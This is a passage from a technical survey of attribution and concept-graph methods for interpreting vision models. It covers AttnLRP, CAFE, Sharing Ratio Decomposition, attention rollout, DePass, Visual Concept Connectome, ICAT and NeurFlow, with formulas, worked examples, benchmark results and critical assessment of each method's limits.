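| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

Most of the improvement comes from the γ-rule, which raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. The special treatment of attention added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues found that gradients are especially noisy in vision transformers and that choosing γ well remains crucial for accurate maps. Readers of an AttnLRP map for a vision model should therefore want to know how the analyst chose γ.

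AttnLRP also leaves out part of the input. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that the existing rules for transformers ignore positional encoding, the information about position that the model adds to the tokens, and therefore violate conservation. This omission should matter most for features that respond to a fixed row or patch whatever the image shows, since little of their activation comes from the pixels.

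### Features that are active away from their evidence

With these rules, an analyst can trace a non-local feature back to the pixels that trigger it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives a rough count of such features. The researchers inspected the first 100 sparse features in each layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches did not match the evidence identified by attribution. Non-local features were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14 of the 100 in layer 22. The count depends on accurate attribution maps, because a map that misplaced the evidence would make a local feature look non-local.

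Kim, Han and Kwak turned this kind of tracing into a method for labelling sparse features, Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE). Sparse features are usually named by looking at the patches where they are most active. CAFE instead starts from a feature's activation in an image and passes relevance back through the sparse autoencoder's encoder, then through the transformer's layers with AttnLRP, to find the feature's effective receptive field in that image. The analyst repeats this for several images that strongly activate the feature and names it after what the highlighted regions share.

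They tested CAFE on a CLIP model's ViT-L/14 image encoder, which is larger than the Base transformers and divides images into 14-pixel squares. For each layer, they trained a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder on 500 million ImageNet patches. In this variant, smaller portions of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations on their own.

Kim, Han and Kwak mainly evaluated CAFE with an insertion test, which measured how quickly the feature's original activation returned. They compared CAFE's ranking of patches with a ranking by the feature's own activation, and CAFE's ranking generally recovered the activation faster across the layers. Among the attribution methods they tried inside CAFE, AttnLRP did best, closely followed by integrated gradients.

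Feature 14 in layer 22 was most active on patches with no obvious common theme, but its evidence maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the researchers named it "Three". They named another feature "Despair". In one image, its most active patch was irrelevant background, but its evidence map highlighted spilled pills.

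CAFE can also explain features of the class token, which has no image patch to display. It traced one such feature, labeled "Green Image", to green regions throughout the scene.

These names are less certain than the maps. The pictures for feature 14 fit "Three", and visual resemblance does not easily explain why they include both the digit and two dogs with a person. But ruling out a response to small groups in general would require pictures that differ only in the number of objects. "Despair" has weaker support, since spilled pills could equally suggest medicine or an overdose. The maps also don't show whether the feature affects CLIP's output, because the propagation starts at the feature. Kim, Han and Kwak disclaim formal causal identification, despite the word "causal" in the 2025 paper's title, and describe their framework as a way to generate plausible explanations.

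### Whether insertion tests can settle which map is right

CAFE's advantage over activation ranking is good evidence that the most active patches are often not the ones that trigger a feature. It is harder to choose between two maps of what triggers a feature, especially when the feature needs several things at once. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits "Three" well. Suppose three objects activate three detectors at 2, 3 and 4, and the feature multiplies these numbers to get 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, AttnLRP's equal split gives the objects relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and removing any one object reduces its output from 24 to 0.

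Insertion and deletion tests give these two maps the same score. The feature stays at zero until all three objects are present, so every order of insertion produces the same curve. It also falls to zero as soon as any object is removed, so the order of deletion makes no difference either.

You et al. tested whether the order of multiplication matters in trained networks by building two small attention networks for handwritten digits that compute the same function in different orders. The correlation between the two networks' AttnLRP maps was 0.79, when it should have been 1. Leaving out softmax made the reordering possible, but it also means the experiment doesn't measure how large the problem is in an ordinary vision transformer.

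Redundant evidence causes the opposite problem. If a feature responds equally to a digit 3 and to three dogs, and a picture contains both, removing either one leaves the activation unchanged, and inserting either one alone restores it fully. A map that matches the removal result would mark both as unimportant, while a map that does well at insertion would give one of them the top rank.

You et al. found such a conflict in BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews by sentiment. They compared each method's scores with the effect of removing one word at a time, then ran a perturbation test like the one for ViT-B/16. Their datasets were SST, which consists of single sentences, and IMDB, which consists of longer reviews.

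| Method | SST: correlation with single-word removal | SST: perturbation score | IMDB: correlation with single-word removal | IMDB: perturbation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word removal | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed much better with single-word removal, but AttnLRP did slightly better on the perturbation test. On IMDB, the measured effects of removing single words scored less than half as well on the perturbation test as either version of LRP. The low score doesn't make those effects wrong, because they are exact for removing one word at a time, while the perturbation test removes many words together. The models and data are textual, but the disagreement doesn't depend on the inputs being words, so it could also arise with image patches.

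A map also depends on how the analyst combines each patch's relevances after propagation, because AttnLRP gives a patch one relevance per channel and the map needs a single number. Kim, Han and Kwak compare two patches with relevances of (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4). Adding the numbers gives 0 and 0.8, so the second patch ranks higher. Adding their absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, which reverses the order. For transformers, they use the Euclidean length of the relevance vector, which gives 1.41 and 0.57 but doesn't distinguish evidence for a feature from evidence against it. An insertion test can show which choice restores the activation faster, but a patch that suppresses the feature may still look bright on the map. For convolutional networks, Kim, Han and Kwak avoid this step by treating each feature vector as a whole and building its receptive field forwards from the pixels.

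## Building attribution up from the pixels

*Respect the model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) introduced Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), which builds attribution forwards through a convolutional network. At each layer, SRD calculates how much each feature vector in the previous layer contributed to each vector in the current layer, then combines the earlier vectors' effective receptive fields in those proportions. It doesn't need a class or unit to start from.

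### Splitting a vector into shares

A convolution adds up what it receives from nearby positions, so each new feature vector is a sum of parts. If $\hat v_{i \to j}$ is the part that position $i$ in the layer below supplies to the vector $v_j$, its share is

$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\hat v_{i \to j} \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{where} \quad v_j = \sum_i \hat v_{i \to j}$$

Han and colleagues call this share the sharing ratio. Suppose the vector (3, 4) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3). Its squared length is 9 + 16 = 25. The first part's inner product with the whole is 2×3 + 1×4 = 10, so its share is 10/25 = 0.4. The second part's inner product is 1×3 + 3×4 = 15, so its share is 15/25 = 0.6. The shares always add up to 1.

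A part that points in the opposite direction from the sum gets a negative share. If (3, 4) is instead the sum of (6, 8) and (−3, −4), the shares are 50/25 = 2 and −25/25 = −1, because the second part cancels half of the first.

A part with a share of zero can still have an effect. The vector (3, 4) is also the sum of (4, −3) and (−1, 7), whose shares are 0 and 1. Without the first part, the vector would be (−1, 7), which could represent something quite different.

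The effective receptive field (ERF) of a vector is the share-weighted sum of the fields below it:

$$\text{ERF}_j = \sum_i \mu_{i \to j}\, \text{ERF}_i$$

The recursion starts at the image, where each pixel's field is the pixel itself. Suppose a new vector gets a share of 0.4 from a vector whose field is half pixel A and half pixel B, and a share of 0.6 from one whose field is half B and half C. The new vector's field is then 0.2 A, 0.5 B and 0.3 C.

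The other operations in a convolutional network fit the same scheme. SRD divides a layer's bias among the positions in proportion to the lengths of their vectors. In max pooling, each position gets credit only for the channels in which it had the largest value. Where a residual connection joins two routes, SRD adds the contributions from both.

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) described these fields as usually roughly Gaussian in shape, whereas SRD computes a separate field for each vector in each image. Han and colleagues interpreted vectors in VGG-16 by taking a vector from a late layer, finding the most similar vectors in other images, and looking at the fields of all of them. One group showed fluffy bird heads, and the vectors one step earlier that contributed most to it were for bird heads, beaks and the heads of small animals.

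However, SRD gives each feature vector a single field. If a vector represents both "wheel" and "yellow", SRD doesn't separate the pixels behind each concept.

### Two choices behind the shares

As the comparison of (1, −1) with (0.4, 0.4) showed, methods that give each channel its own relevance need a further rule to combine the channels. SRD's formula also contains such a rule, which gives more weight to channels with larger values, although Kim, Han and Kwak argue that SRD avoids the problem by treating the vector as the basic unit. In the first example, basic LRP would credit the part (2, 1) with 2/3 of the first channel's activation and 1/4 of the second's. Averaging these with weights of 9/25 and 16/25, the channels' portions of the vector's squared length, gives 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.4, which is SRD's share.

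The second choice is to compute shares before the activation function. Suppose a vector at that point is (3, −4), the sum of two parts, (3, 0) and (0, −4), whose shares are 0.36 and 0.64. ReLU turns the vector into (3, 0), so removing the second part would change nothing in the next layer, even though it has the larger share.

Han and colleagues defend this choice with an experiment on inactive units. They ran an image through a network, recorded which units were on or off and which positions max pooling selected, then replaced the image with zeros while keeping that pattern fixed. ResNet-50 still classified 56.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 74.4% normally. The pattern evidently carries much of the information about the class, but the experiment doesn't establish how much credit a part deserves for keeping a particular unit off.

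### From receptive fields to a class

To explain a class score, SRD adds up the fields of the last convolutional layer, with a weight for each position:

$$\phi_c = \sum_i w_i^c\, \text{ERF}_i, \qquad w_i^c = \max\left(\Phi_i^c - \bar\Phi_i,\ 0\right)$$

Here $\Phi_i^c$ is a Grad-CAM score. It multiplies each channel's activation at position $i$ by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to that channel, then sums the products over channels. Subtracting $\bar\Phi_i$, the mean over all classes, removes evidence that supports every class equally.

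The claim that SRD relies only on the forward computation doesn't hold for this last step, because the class weights come from gradients. The weights also don't have to add up to 1 or to the logit, so the finished map ranks pixels but doesn't divide the class score among them.

### The comparison on ImageNet-S50

Han and colleagues compared SRD with 13 other methods on ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 images with outlined objects. They used five measures:

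- The Pointing Game counts how often the brightest point of the map falls on the object, with a margin of 15 pixels.
- Attribution localisation is the fraction of positive attribution inside the outline.
- Sparseness is higher when a few pixels hold most of the attribution.
- Fidelity is the correlation between the attribution of 200 randomly chosen pixels and the drop in the logit when those pixels are set to zero.
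- Stability measures how much the map changes when the image receives random noise, so lower is better.

The table shows two versions of SRD, one with a 28×28 map and one at the full 224×224 resolution. A third version, at 7×7, didn't come first on any measure.

| Network and measure | SRD, 28×28 | SRD, full resolution | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Pointing Game | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.945 (Grad-CAM) |
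| VGG-16, localisation | 0.566 | 0.561 | 0.582 (Score-CAM) |
| VGG-16, sparseness | 0.629 | 0.788 | 0.711 (Guided Backpropagation) |
| VGG-16, fidelity | 0.206 | 0.069 | 0.199 (LayerCAM) |
| VGG-16, stability | 0.406 | 0.099 | 0.100 (Guided Backpropagation) |
| ResNet-50, Pointing Game | 0.952 | 0.953 | 0.946 (Grad-CAM) |
| ResNet-50, localisation | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.498 (Guided Backpropagation) |
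| ResNet-50, sparseness | 0.628 | 0.724 | 0.741 (Guided Backpropagation) |
| ResNet-50, fidelity | 0.142 | 0.082 | 0.135 (LayerCAM) |
| ResNet-50, stability | 0.375 | 0.104 | 0.105 (an LRP variant) |

One of the two SRD versions came first in eight of the ten rows, but often narrowly. In the Pointing Game, the lead was about two images for VGG-16 and five for ResNet-50. Neither version did well on everything. The 28×28 maps were much less stable, and the full-resolution maps had lower fidelity than FullGrad, another gradient-based method, which scored 0.107 on VGG-16 and 0.123 on ResNet-50.

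SRD's clearest gain was in localisation on ResNet-50, and most of it came from the last step, which subtracts the mean from the Grad-CAM scores and removes negative values before using them as weights. When Kim, Han and Kwak used the raw scores instead, full-resolution SRD scored 0.507, barely above Guided Backpropagation's 0.498. The other methods might also improve with this step.

High Pointing Game scores can be easy to obtain. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that a fixed bright area in the middle of the map, which does not depend on the image, saturates the measure on datasets of large, centred objects. Localisation measures also reward attribution on the object whether or not the network relied on it, so a correct map for a bird classifier that uses the water would score badly.

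SRD has a practical advantage in networks without ReLU. Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, with six different activation functions. SRD had the highest fidelity with all six, though with one of them it beat FullGrad by only 0.214 to 0.209.

### Images altered to distort the explanation

A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can produce a very different attribution map while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. Han and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with 100 pairs of ImageNet images. For each pair, they searched for a change to the first image that would make its map resemble the second's, while penalising any change in the logits. No colour value could change by more than 8 levels out of 255.

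SRD's maps stayed closer to the originals than those of five other methods that produce full-resolution maps, on two measures of similarity. In one example, SRD's map still showed a goldfish after the image was altered, while the other methods' maps no longer did.

The experiment tested only part of SRD, because Han and colleagues set all the class weights to 1 to exclude the influence of Grad-CAM. The result therefore applies to the combined receptive fields and not to the maps for a class. Resistance to manipulation is also different from accuracy, since a map that never changed would resist every attack.

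SRD's other limit is that the results above provide no evidence about how it works in transformers. In 2024, Han and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks, though they called the extension to other architectures straightforward. In their 2026 framework, Kim, Han and Kwak used SRD for convolutional networks but AttnLRP for vision transformers.

### Attention rollout

Transformers have had a simple forward method since 2020, when Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout for language models. It treats attention weights as the proportions in which tokens mix. For each layer $l$, it averages the attention matrices of all heads to get $W_l$, then gives half the weight to each token's own previous vector, to represent the residual connection:

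$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R_l = A_l R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The matrix $I$ leaves every token as it was. After the last layer, the class token's row of $R$ gives the map.

Suppose a network has two layers, a class token and two patches. In the first layer, the left patch attends only to the right patch, and the class token attends only to itself. In the second, the class token attends only to the left patch. Attribution based on the last layer's attention alone would give all the credit to the left patch. Under rollout, the left patch's token is half left and half right after the first layer, so after the second the class token is half itself, a quarter left and a quarter right.

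Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared the class token's scores with the effect of removing one word at a time. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage almost disappeared in a larger model for film reviews, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They warned that the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

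Rollout ignores what the tokens contain. A token may give another token a large attention weight but receive almost nothing from it, because the matrices that transform the other token's content shrink it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists those matrices, normalisation and the MLPs among the parts that rollout leaves out. Rollout also never assigns a negative share, and it gives the residual connection a share of one half in every layer and for every image.

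Repeated mixing can also make rollout less able to distinguish between tokens. Biccari and colleagues measured the largest difference between any two rows of the rollout matrix, which is 0 when all the tokens have the same sources. This difference shrank with depth in transformers that predicted people's age from metabolic measurements. If the same happens in a vision transformer, rollout will give nearly the same map for every token in a late layer, however different their contents are.

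The map also doesn't depend on the class, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) pointed out. A photograph of a cat and a dog has one rollout map, which can't separate the evidence for "cat" from that for "dog". *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and found that rollout's maps were stable but located objects poorly. The benchmark could apply rollout to only one of its seven transformers, the plain ViT-B/16, because the others lacked a class token that attends to the whole image.

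### Carrying content forward

Some later methods keep rollout's basic form. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) multiplies the attention matrices from only a selected range of layers, which estimated patch relevance better than using all layers or only the last. *GMAR* (2025) weights attention heads using gradients, so it needs an output to differentiate. *Token Transformation Matters* (2024) tracks how each layer both mixes and transforms the tokens.

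A larger change is to carry vectors forward instead of single numbers. *DecompX* (2023) splits every token's vector into parts from different input tokens and passes the parts through every layer and the classifier. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for language models. It holds the attention weights and the activations inside each MLP at their actual values, so that the parts still add up exactly to the model's vector at every layer.

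This allows an analyst to choose a concept after the forward pass. If $h_i$ is a token's vector and $h_{i,m}$ is the part that came from input token $m$, the activation along a direction $v$ divides as follows:

$$v \cdot h_i = \sum_m v \cdot h_{i,m}$$

The direction could be a concept activation vector. Hong and colleagues used DePass to trace the activation of a probe for untruthful statements to words in the prompt. When they gave Llama-2-7B false information along with factual questions, its accuracy was 10%. Masking the words that contributed most to the "untruthful" direction raised it to 43%, compared with 26% when they chose words by the older method of applying the probe to each word's own activations. On one of two tests with the smallest model, however, accuracy was 52% with DePass and 60% with the older method.

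A decomposition whose parts add up exactly can still assign credit badly. DePass distributes the output of each MLP unit among the parts with a softmax over their contributions to that unit's input. Suppose one of 197 tokens contributes 2 and the others contribute nothing. The softmax gives that token less than 4% of the credit and divides the rest among tokens that had no influence on the unit. Hong and colleagues tested DePass only on language models, so how well this rule works on image patches is unknown.

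### Comparing the two directions

An analyst can study how a representation forms without choosing an output. To find which pixels produced each feature vector in a layer, the analyst can run SRD once and read all the fields. But to find which pixels supported a decision such as "bus", the analyst must select the bus score. Similarly, tracing a single sparse feature requires selecting that feature. DePass lets the analyst make this selection later, but it is still required.

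The forward and backward directions also differ in how much memory and computation they need. In the third stage of ResNet-50, SRD's forward pass keeps a map of 50,176 pixels for each of 196 positions, or about 9.8 million numbers if it stores every pixel. A backward pass for one class ends with a single map, but separate maps for all 196 vectors would take 196 backward passes. Basic LRP could also run forwards, since its proportions don't depend on the output, but it would need a map for every unit at every position, 1,024 times as many as SRD needs at this stage. Carrying whole vectors also takes a lot of memory. For ViT-B/16, splitting each of the 197 tokens into 197 parts takes about 30 million numbers per layer, compared with about 150,000 for the ordinary activations.

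Forward and backward runs give the same map if they use the same shares and class weights, as Han and colleagues proved for SRD. Both multiply the shares along each path from a pixel to the output, then add up the products to get the pixel's attribution. The order of multiplication affects the amount of work but not the result. If an SRD map differs from an LRP map, the cause is the rule for dividing credit or the class weights, not the direction. Checking that forward and backward runs of SRD agree is a useful test of the code, but it can't validate the shares, because both runs give the same credit to a part that ReLU later discards.

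## Linking groups of features between layers with gradients

An attribution map links a feature directly to pixels but omits the steps between them. A map for "bus" may highlight a wheel without showing whether the network first combined the wheel with the road beneath it. A concept graph records these steps. Its nodes are concepts at particular layers, and its edges measure how strongly an earlier concept influences a later one. Concept relevance propagation produces such graphs from single units. Because a unit may respond to several unrelated things, other methods use groups of features as nodes.

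### Building a Visual Concept Connectome

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) introduced a way to build such a graph for one class without labelled concepts. The analyst supplies 50 photographs of the class, such as tow trucks, and chooses the layers to study.

VCC first cuts the photographs into segments. At the last of the chosen layers, it clusters the feature vectors within each photograph, so that positions with similar vectors form one segment. It then divides each segment again using the feature vectors from the chosen layer before that, and repeats this back to the earliest chosen layer. For example, a segment showing the lower half of a truck might split into wheels and road. Although this step works from the last layer to the earliest, it doesn't pass attribution backwards.

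The second step turns segments into concepts. A segment's original feature vectors contain information from the rest of the picture. To remove it, Kowal and colleagues black out everything outside the segment, run the result through the network, and average the layer's activations over all positions. They sort these averages into 25 clusters per layer and drop the small ones. The centre of each remaining cluster is a node. However, a wheel on a black background may activate the network differently from a wheel in an intact photograph.

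The third step weights the edges with interlayer TCAV. Ordinary TCAV tests whether a step along a concept's direction raises a class logit. The interlayer version tests whether the step brings a later layer's activations closer to a later concept. Let $h(x)$ be the earlier layer's activations for a segment $x$, $g$ the part of the network between the two layers, $v$ the earlier concept's CAV and $q$ the centre of the later concept's cluster. The sensitivity is

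$$S(x) = -\nabla \lVert g(h(x)) - q \rVert \cdot v$$

with the gradient taken at $h(x)$. The edge weight is the share of the later concept's segments, $M$, for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$e = \frac{|\{x \in M : S(x) > 0\}|}{|M|}$$

The printed formula lacks a minus sign, since according to the accompanying text a positive score means that the activations move closer to the later concept. Suppose the later activations are (1, 0) and the concept's centre is (4, 4), a distance of 5. If a step along $v$ raises only the first number, the distance shrinks at a rate of 3/5, which is a slope of −0.6. The minus sign is needed to give this step toward the concept a score of +0.6. As printed, the formula would turn an edge of 0.9 into one of 0.1. The pseudocode in the appendix also lacks the minus sign, and it counts slopes above 1 instead of above 0.

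Links from the last layer to the class are ordinary TCAV scores. Kowal and colleagues keep only links that pass TCAV's significance test against 0.5, using 20 sets of random images. A weight of 0.2 that passes the test therefore indicates a negative link, because the step moved the later activations away from the concept for four segments out of five.

### From colours to "tow truck"

Kowal and colleagues built a "tow truck" graph from all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. In the first layer, a concept for oriented patterns and one for brown feed a second-layer concept that combines green and brown with an orientation. In layer 8, concepts for wheels and regions of asphalt feed a layer 9 concept, "wheel on the road". By layer 13, a concept for the trucks and one for their surroundings, including trees, people and the car being towed, both strongly influence the class.

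Object and background concepts are also partly separate in a smaller graph, for "jay" in GoogLeNet. The late bird concepts draw on bird parts, branches and background, while the late background concepts draw only on earlier background concepts. The last layer has one concept for blue jays and another for other jays.

The progression from parts to wholes in these graphs is partly a product of the method. Every segment at layer 8 lies inside a segment at layer 9, so a "wheel on the road" segment would split into pieces such as wheel and road even if the network never combined the two. Only the edge weights are evidence that the network combines them, and these weights measure how sensitive the later features are to the earlier ones, which doesn't establish that the network uses the earlier ones.

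### Testing the segments, concepts and links

Kowal and colleagues tested each step separately. For the segments, they compared average size with the receptive field at four layers:

| Layer studied | Receptive field in VGG-16 | Segment size, VGG-16 | Segment size, ResNet-50 | Segment size, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 pixels | 3.5% of the image | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 32 pixels | 6.8% | 11.9% | 24.4% |
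| 3 | 80 pixels | 15.5% | 23.9% | 35.8% |
| 4 | 176 pixels | 46.8% | 47.9% | 54.1% |

Segments from an older method, which divides the image by colour, covered 1–3% of the image at every layer. VCC's segments grew with depth, as Kowal and colleagues intended, but this is weak evidence that they match what each layer represents, because repeated cutting makes the segments at earlier layers smaller in any network. VCC's segments also grew in the transformer, where every layer's theoretical receptive field is the whole image.

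*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* tested its concepts on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes by subtracting one randomly chosen concept direction at each of four layers. In every network tested, accuracy fell faster than with random directions. For MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, the paper's supplement gives an area under the accuracy curve of 0.24 for concepts and 0.32 for random directions. This shows that the concept directions matter to the network. However, real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a direction taken from real images should matter more than a random one even if it represents no distinct concept. Concepts from unrelated classes would have been a harder comparison.

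Kowal and colleagues calculated a concept's average path strength by averaging the edge weights along each path from the concept to the class, then averaging over all paths. If one path has weights of 0.9 and 0.7 and another has 0.3 and 0.9, their strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, and the average is 0.7. Across concepts, average path strength correlated positively with the sum of the class logits the network gave to the concept's segments on their own.

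The correlation makes it unlikely that the published weights have the wrong sign, but it's limited evidence for the links between layers. Every path ends in an ordinary TCAV score, which could account for part of the correlation. Depth could too, since a late segment shows more of the object and usually has fewer links between it and the class. Averaging is also a lenient way to score a path, because a path with weights of 1 and 0 gets 0.5 even though its second link moved no segment's activations closer to the next concept.

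### Convolutional networks and transformers in VCC

In the four-layer graphs, averaged over 50 classes, early layers had more concepts and lower edge weights than late layers. Every network ended with about two concepts, usually the object and its background. The number of links per concept fell with depth in convolutional networks but stayed about the same in transformers until the last layer, where the weights of the final links also varied more. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this variation may reflect an ability to give some concepts more weight than others, which could help explain why transformers classify better.

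For "tow truck", more than half of ResNet-50's late concepts showed mainly background. MViT, a transformer whose grid of tokens shrinks with depth, had only one such concept.

Some of the pattern depends on which layers the analyst picks. In graphs of every layer, built for ten classes, the average edge weight fell towards the end of VGG-16 instead of rising. In MobileNetV3 the average dropped sharply just before the final layer, and in MViT it stayed steady. The number of concepts peaked 30–40% of the way through each network, at around 20, but the clustering allowed no more than 25. A graph of every layer takes about 36 hours to compute on one graphics card, compared with 15 minutes for a graph of four layers.

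Training also affects the graphs. The final links had an average weight of 0.917 in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 0.634 in CLIP's ResNet-50, so differences between a few convolutional networks and a few transformers may not come from the architecture. In the ImageNet version, links at the first of the four layers averaged 0.41. A share below one half means that the steps moved activations away from the later concept more often than towards it, although Kowal and colleagues call early links weak.

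### Comparing a mistake with two class graphs

Kowal and colleagues also used VCC to examine a tricycle that ResNet-50 had labelled a rickshaw. They cut the photograph into segments, averaged each segment's activations, and found the nearest concept in the "tricycle" and "rickshaw" graphs. The wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the background and a collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second studied layer onwards, as did most segments. In a church that the network had labelled a vault, the door matched a church concept, but regions around it matched vault concepts.

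The hood is a plausible cause of the first mistake, but the comparison uses the nodes of the graphs and not their links. Late activations close to rickshaw concepts are also unsurprising in a picture that the network classified as a rickshaw. The matches at the second layer are more informative because they come well before the decision. Removing the hood's concept and running the network again would test whether it caused the error.

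### Attributing one concept to earlier ones

A VCC link summarises many photographs. Kim, Han and Kwak introduced Interlayer Concept Attribution (ICAT) to calculate links for a single photograph, and they call the resulting network an Interlayer Concept Graph. *Decompose the model* (2024) had already combined the same way of finding concepts with a generalised form of integrated gradients.

ICAT's nodes come from all ImageNet classes together. Kim, Han and Kwak sampled one feature vector from each of 50,000 images, favouring positions that contributed more to the output, which keeps sky and grass from dominating the sample. Bisecting k-means then splits these vectors into ever smaller clusters, and each cluster's centre becomes a concept. There are eight times as many concepts as units, so the last stage of ResNet-50 has 16,384 concepts for 50,000 vectors, or about three vectors per concept.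 Some of these concepts may therefore be little more than a few similar image patches.

They chose this clustering over sparse autoencoders because it reconstructed the activations better in six of the eight layers they report. But in those six layers, the autoencoder's error was larger than the activations, which is worse than replacing every activation with zero. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a well-trained autoencoder would perform. The clustering also had large errors, at 37% to 69% of the activations' size.

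To link an earlier layer $a$ to a later layer $b$, ICAT copies the part of the network between them and ignores the rest. It then rewrites each feature vector $x_p$ at layer $a$ as a sum of a few concepts, the columns of a matrix $V$, by finding the coefficients $u_p$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_p - V u_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert u_p \rVert_1$$

The loss resembles a sparse autoencoder's, but the dictionary is fixed and only the coefficients change. ICAT runs the rewritten activations, $\hat X$, through the copied layers and compares the resulting vectors $\tilde x_i$ with the later concept $v_t$:

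$$S(\hat X) = \sum_i u_{it} \cos(\tilde x_i, v_t)$$

Here $u_{it}$ is the later concept's coefficient at position $i$. If two positions have coefficients of 2 and 0.5 and cosines of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. The link from an earlier concept $v_q$ is that concept's share of the score, added up over positions. With integrated gradients, it is

$$\text{ICAT}(v_q \to v_t) = \sum_p u_{pq} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\alpha \hat X)}{\partial u_{pq}}\, d\alpha$$

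An ICAT link has a size as well as a sign. An earlier concept that is absent from the photograph has a coefficient of zero, so it gets no credit, whereas VCC would still count its slope. However, the cosine does not depend on length, so an earlier concept that makes a later vector longer without changing its direction also gets no credit.

ICAT doesn't use the layers after $b$ to compute a link, so the link is the same whichever class the analyst wants to explain. The finished graph varies by class because it shows only the concepts that contribute most to the chosen class.

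### Choosing an attribution method for ICAT

The formula does not specify how to divide the credit, so Kim, Han and Kwak compared several attribution methods on ResNet-50, using 100 validation images and pairs of neighbouring layers from a selection of six. In their insertion and deletion tests, they removed an earlier concept by setting its coefficients to zero, and measured the match to the later concept as the highest cosine at any position. Integrated gradients made the match fall most steeply during deletion and rise fastest during insertion, ahead of LRP, gradient multiplied by input and two other methods.

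These tests change the activations, so they are better evidence of influence than a gradient. But they start from the rewritten activations, which leave out a substantial part of the originals, so the ranking of earlier concepts may be right for the approximation but wrong for the intact network. Kim, Han and Kwak also didn't test VCC's edge weights in the same way, so we can't tell from the results which method ranks links better.

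### A correct, a mistaken and an attacked prediction

Kim, Han and Kwak found that "red" was crucial for the house finch class in a picture of the bird, even though it occupied little of the mostly grey image. Its influence passed through higher concepts such as "bird chest". Similar-looking classes shared "round head" and "bird torso" with the finch but not its red plumage. Concepts come from all classes together, so the same node can appear in the graphs of several birds.

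In another example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph has two main routes. One runs from the lower half of the picture through striped faces and legs to "tiger cat" and "tiger", and the other runs from the upper half to "boxer". The graph separates the evidence for the two labels by location, but it doesn't show why the evidence for "boxer" outweighed the evidence for "tiger cat".

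Kim, Han and Kwak also altered a photograph of a border collie so that the network labelled it a sea slug. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction most misleads the network. In the graph, a strong concept for black and white stripes, normally associated with the dog's fur, combines with a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept to produce "sea slug". The wrinkle concept draws on earlier concepts for white fur, a rounded ear and wrinkle-like shapes.

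On this account, the attack mostly redirected concepts that the dog would activate anyway. The evidence for this hypothesis is one picture. The concepts' names come from unaltered photographs, so they may not describe what activates the same directions after an attack. A stronger test would remove the wrinkle concept and check whether the prediction returned to "border collie".

### Groups of units in NeurFlow

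VCC and ICAT represent concepts as directions that may involve every unit of a layer. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for small groups of units. It defines a unit's concept as the 50 image patches that activate it most, out of about 2,500 crops of images that the network assigns to the class under study.

NeurFlow starts at the class logit and works backwards. For each unit $a$, it looks for up to 16 units in the previous layer whose removal would most change $a$'s top 50 patches. A layer of 1,024 units has more than $10^{34}$ sets of 16, too many to test, so NeurFlow scores each unit by integrated gradients and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute scores. It then repeats the search for each unit it kept.

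Because a unit may respond to unrelated things, NeurFlow clusters its 50 patches and gives each cluster $j$ its own links. If $T_j(a,s)$ is the integrated-gradient score of an earlier unit $s$ over that cluster, the link is

$$w_j(a,s) = \frac{T_j(a,s)}{\sum_{s'} |T_j(a,s')|}$$

Scores of 6, −3 and 1 become links of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. NeurFlow then groups units whose patch clusters produce similar activations. To link two groups, it adds up the links between their units. If the units with links of 0.6 and 0.1 belong to one group, that group's link is 0.7. A unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts can belong to two groups.

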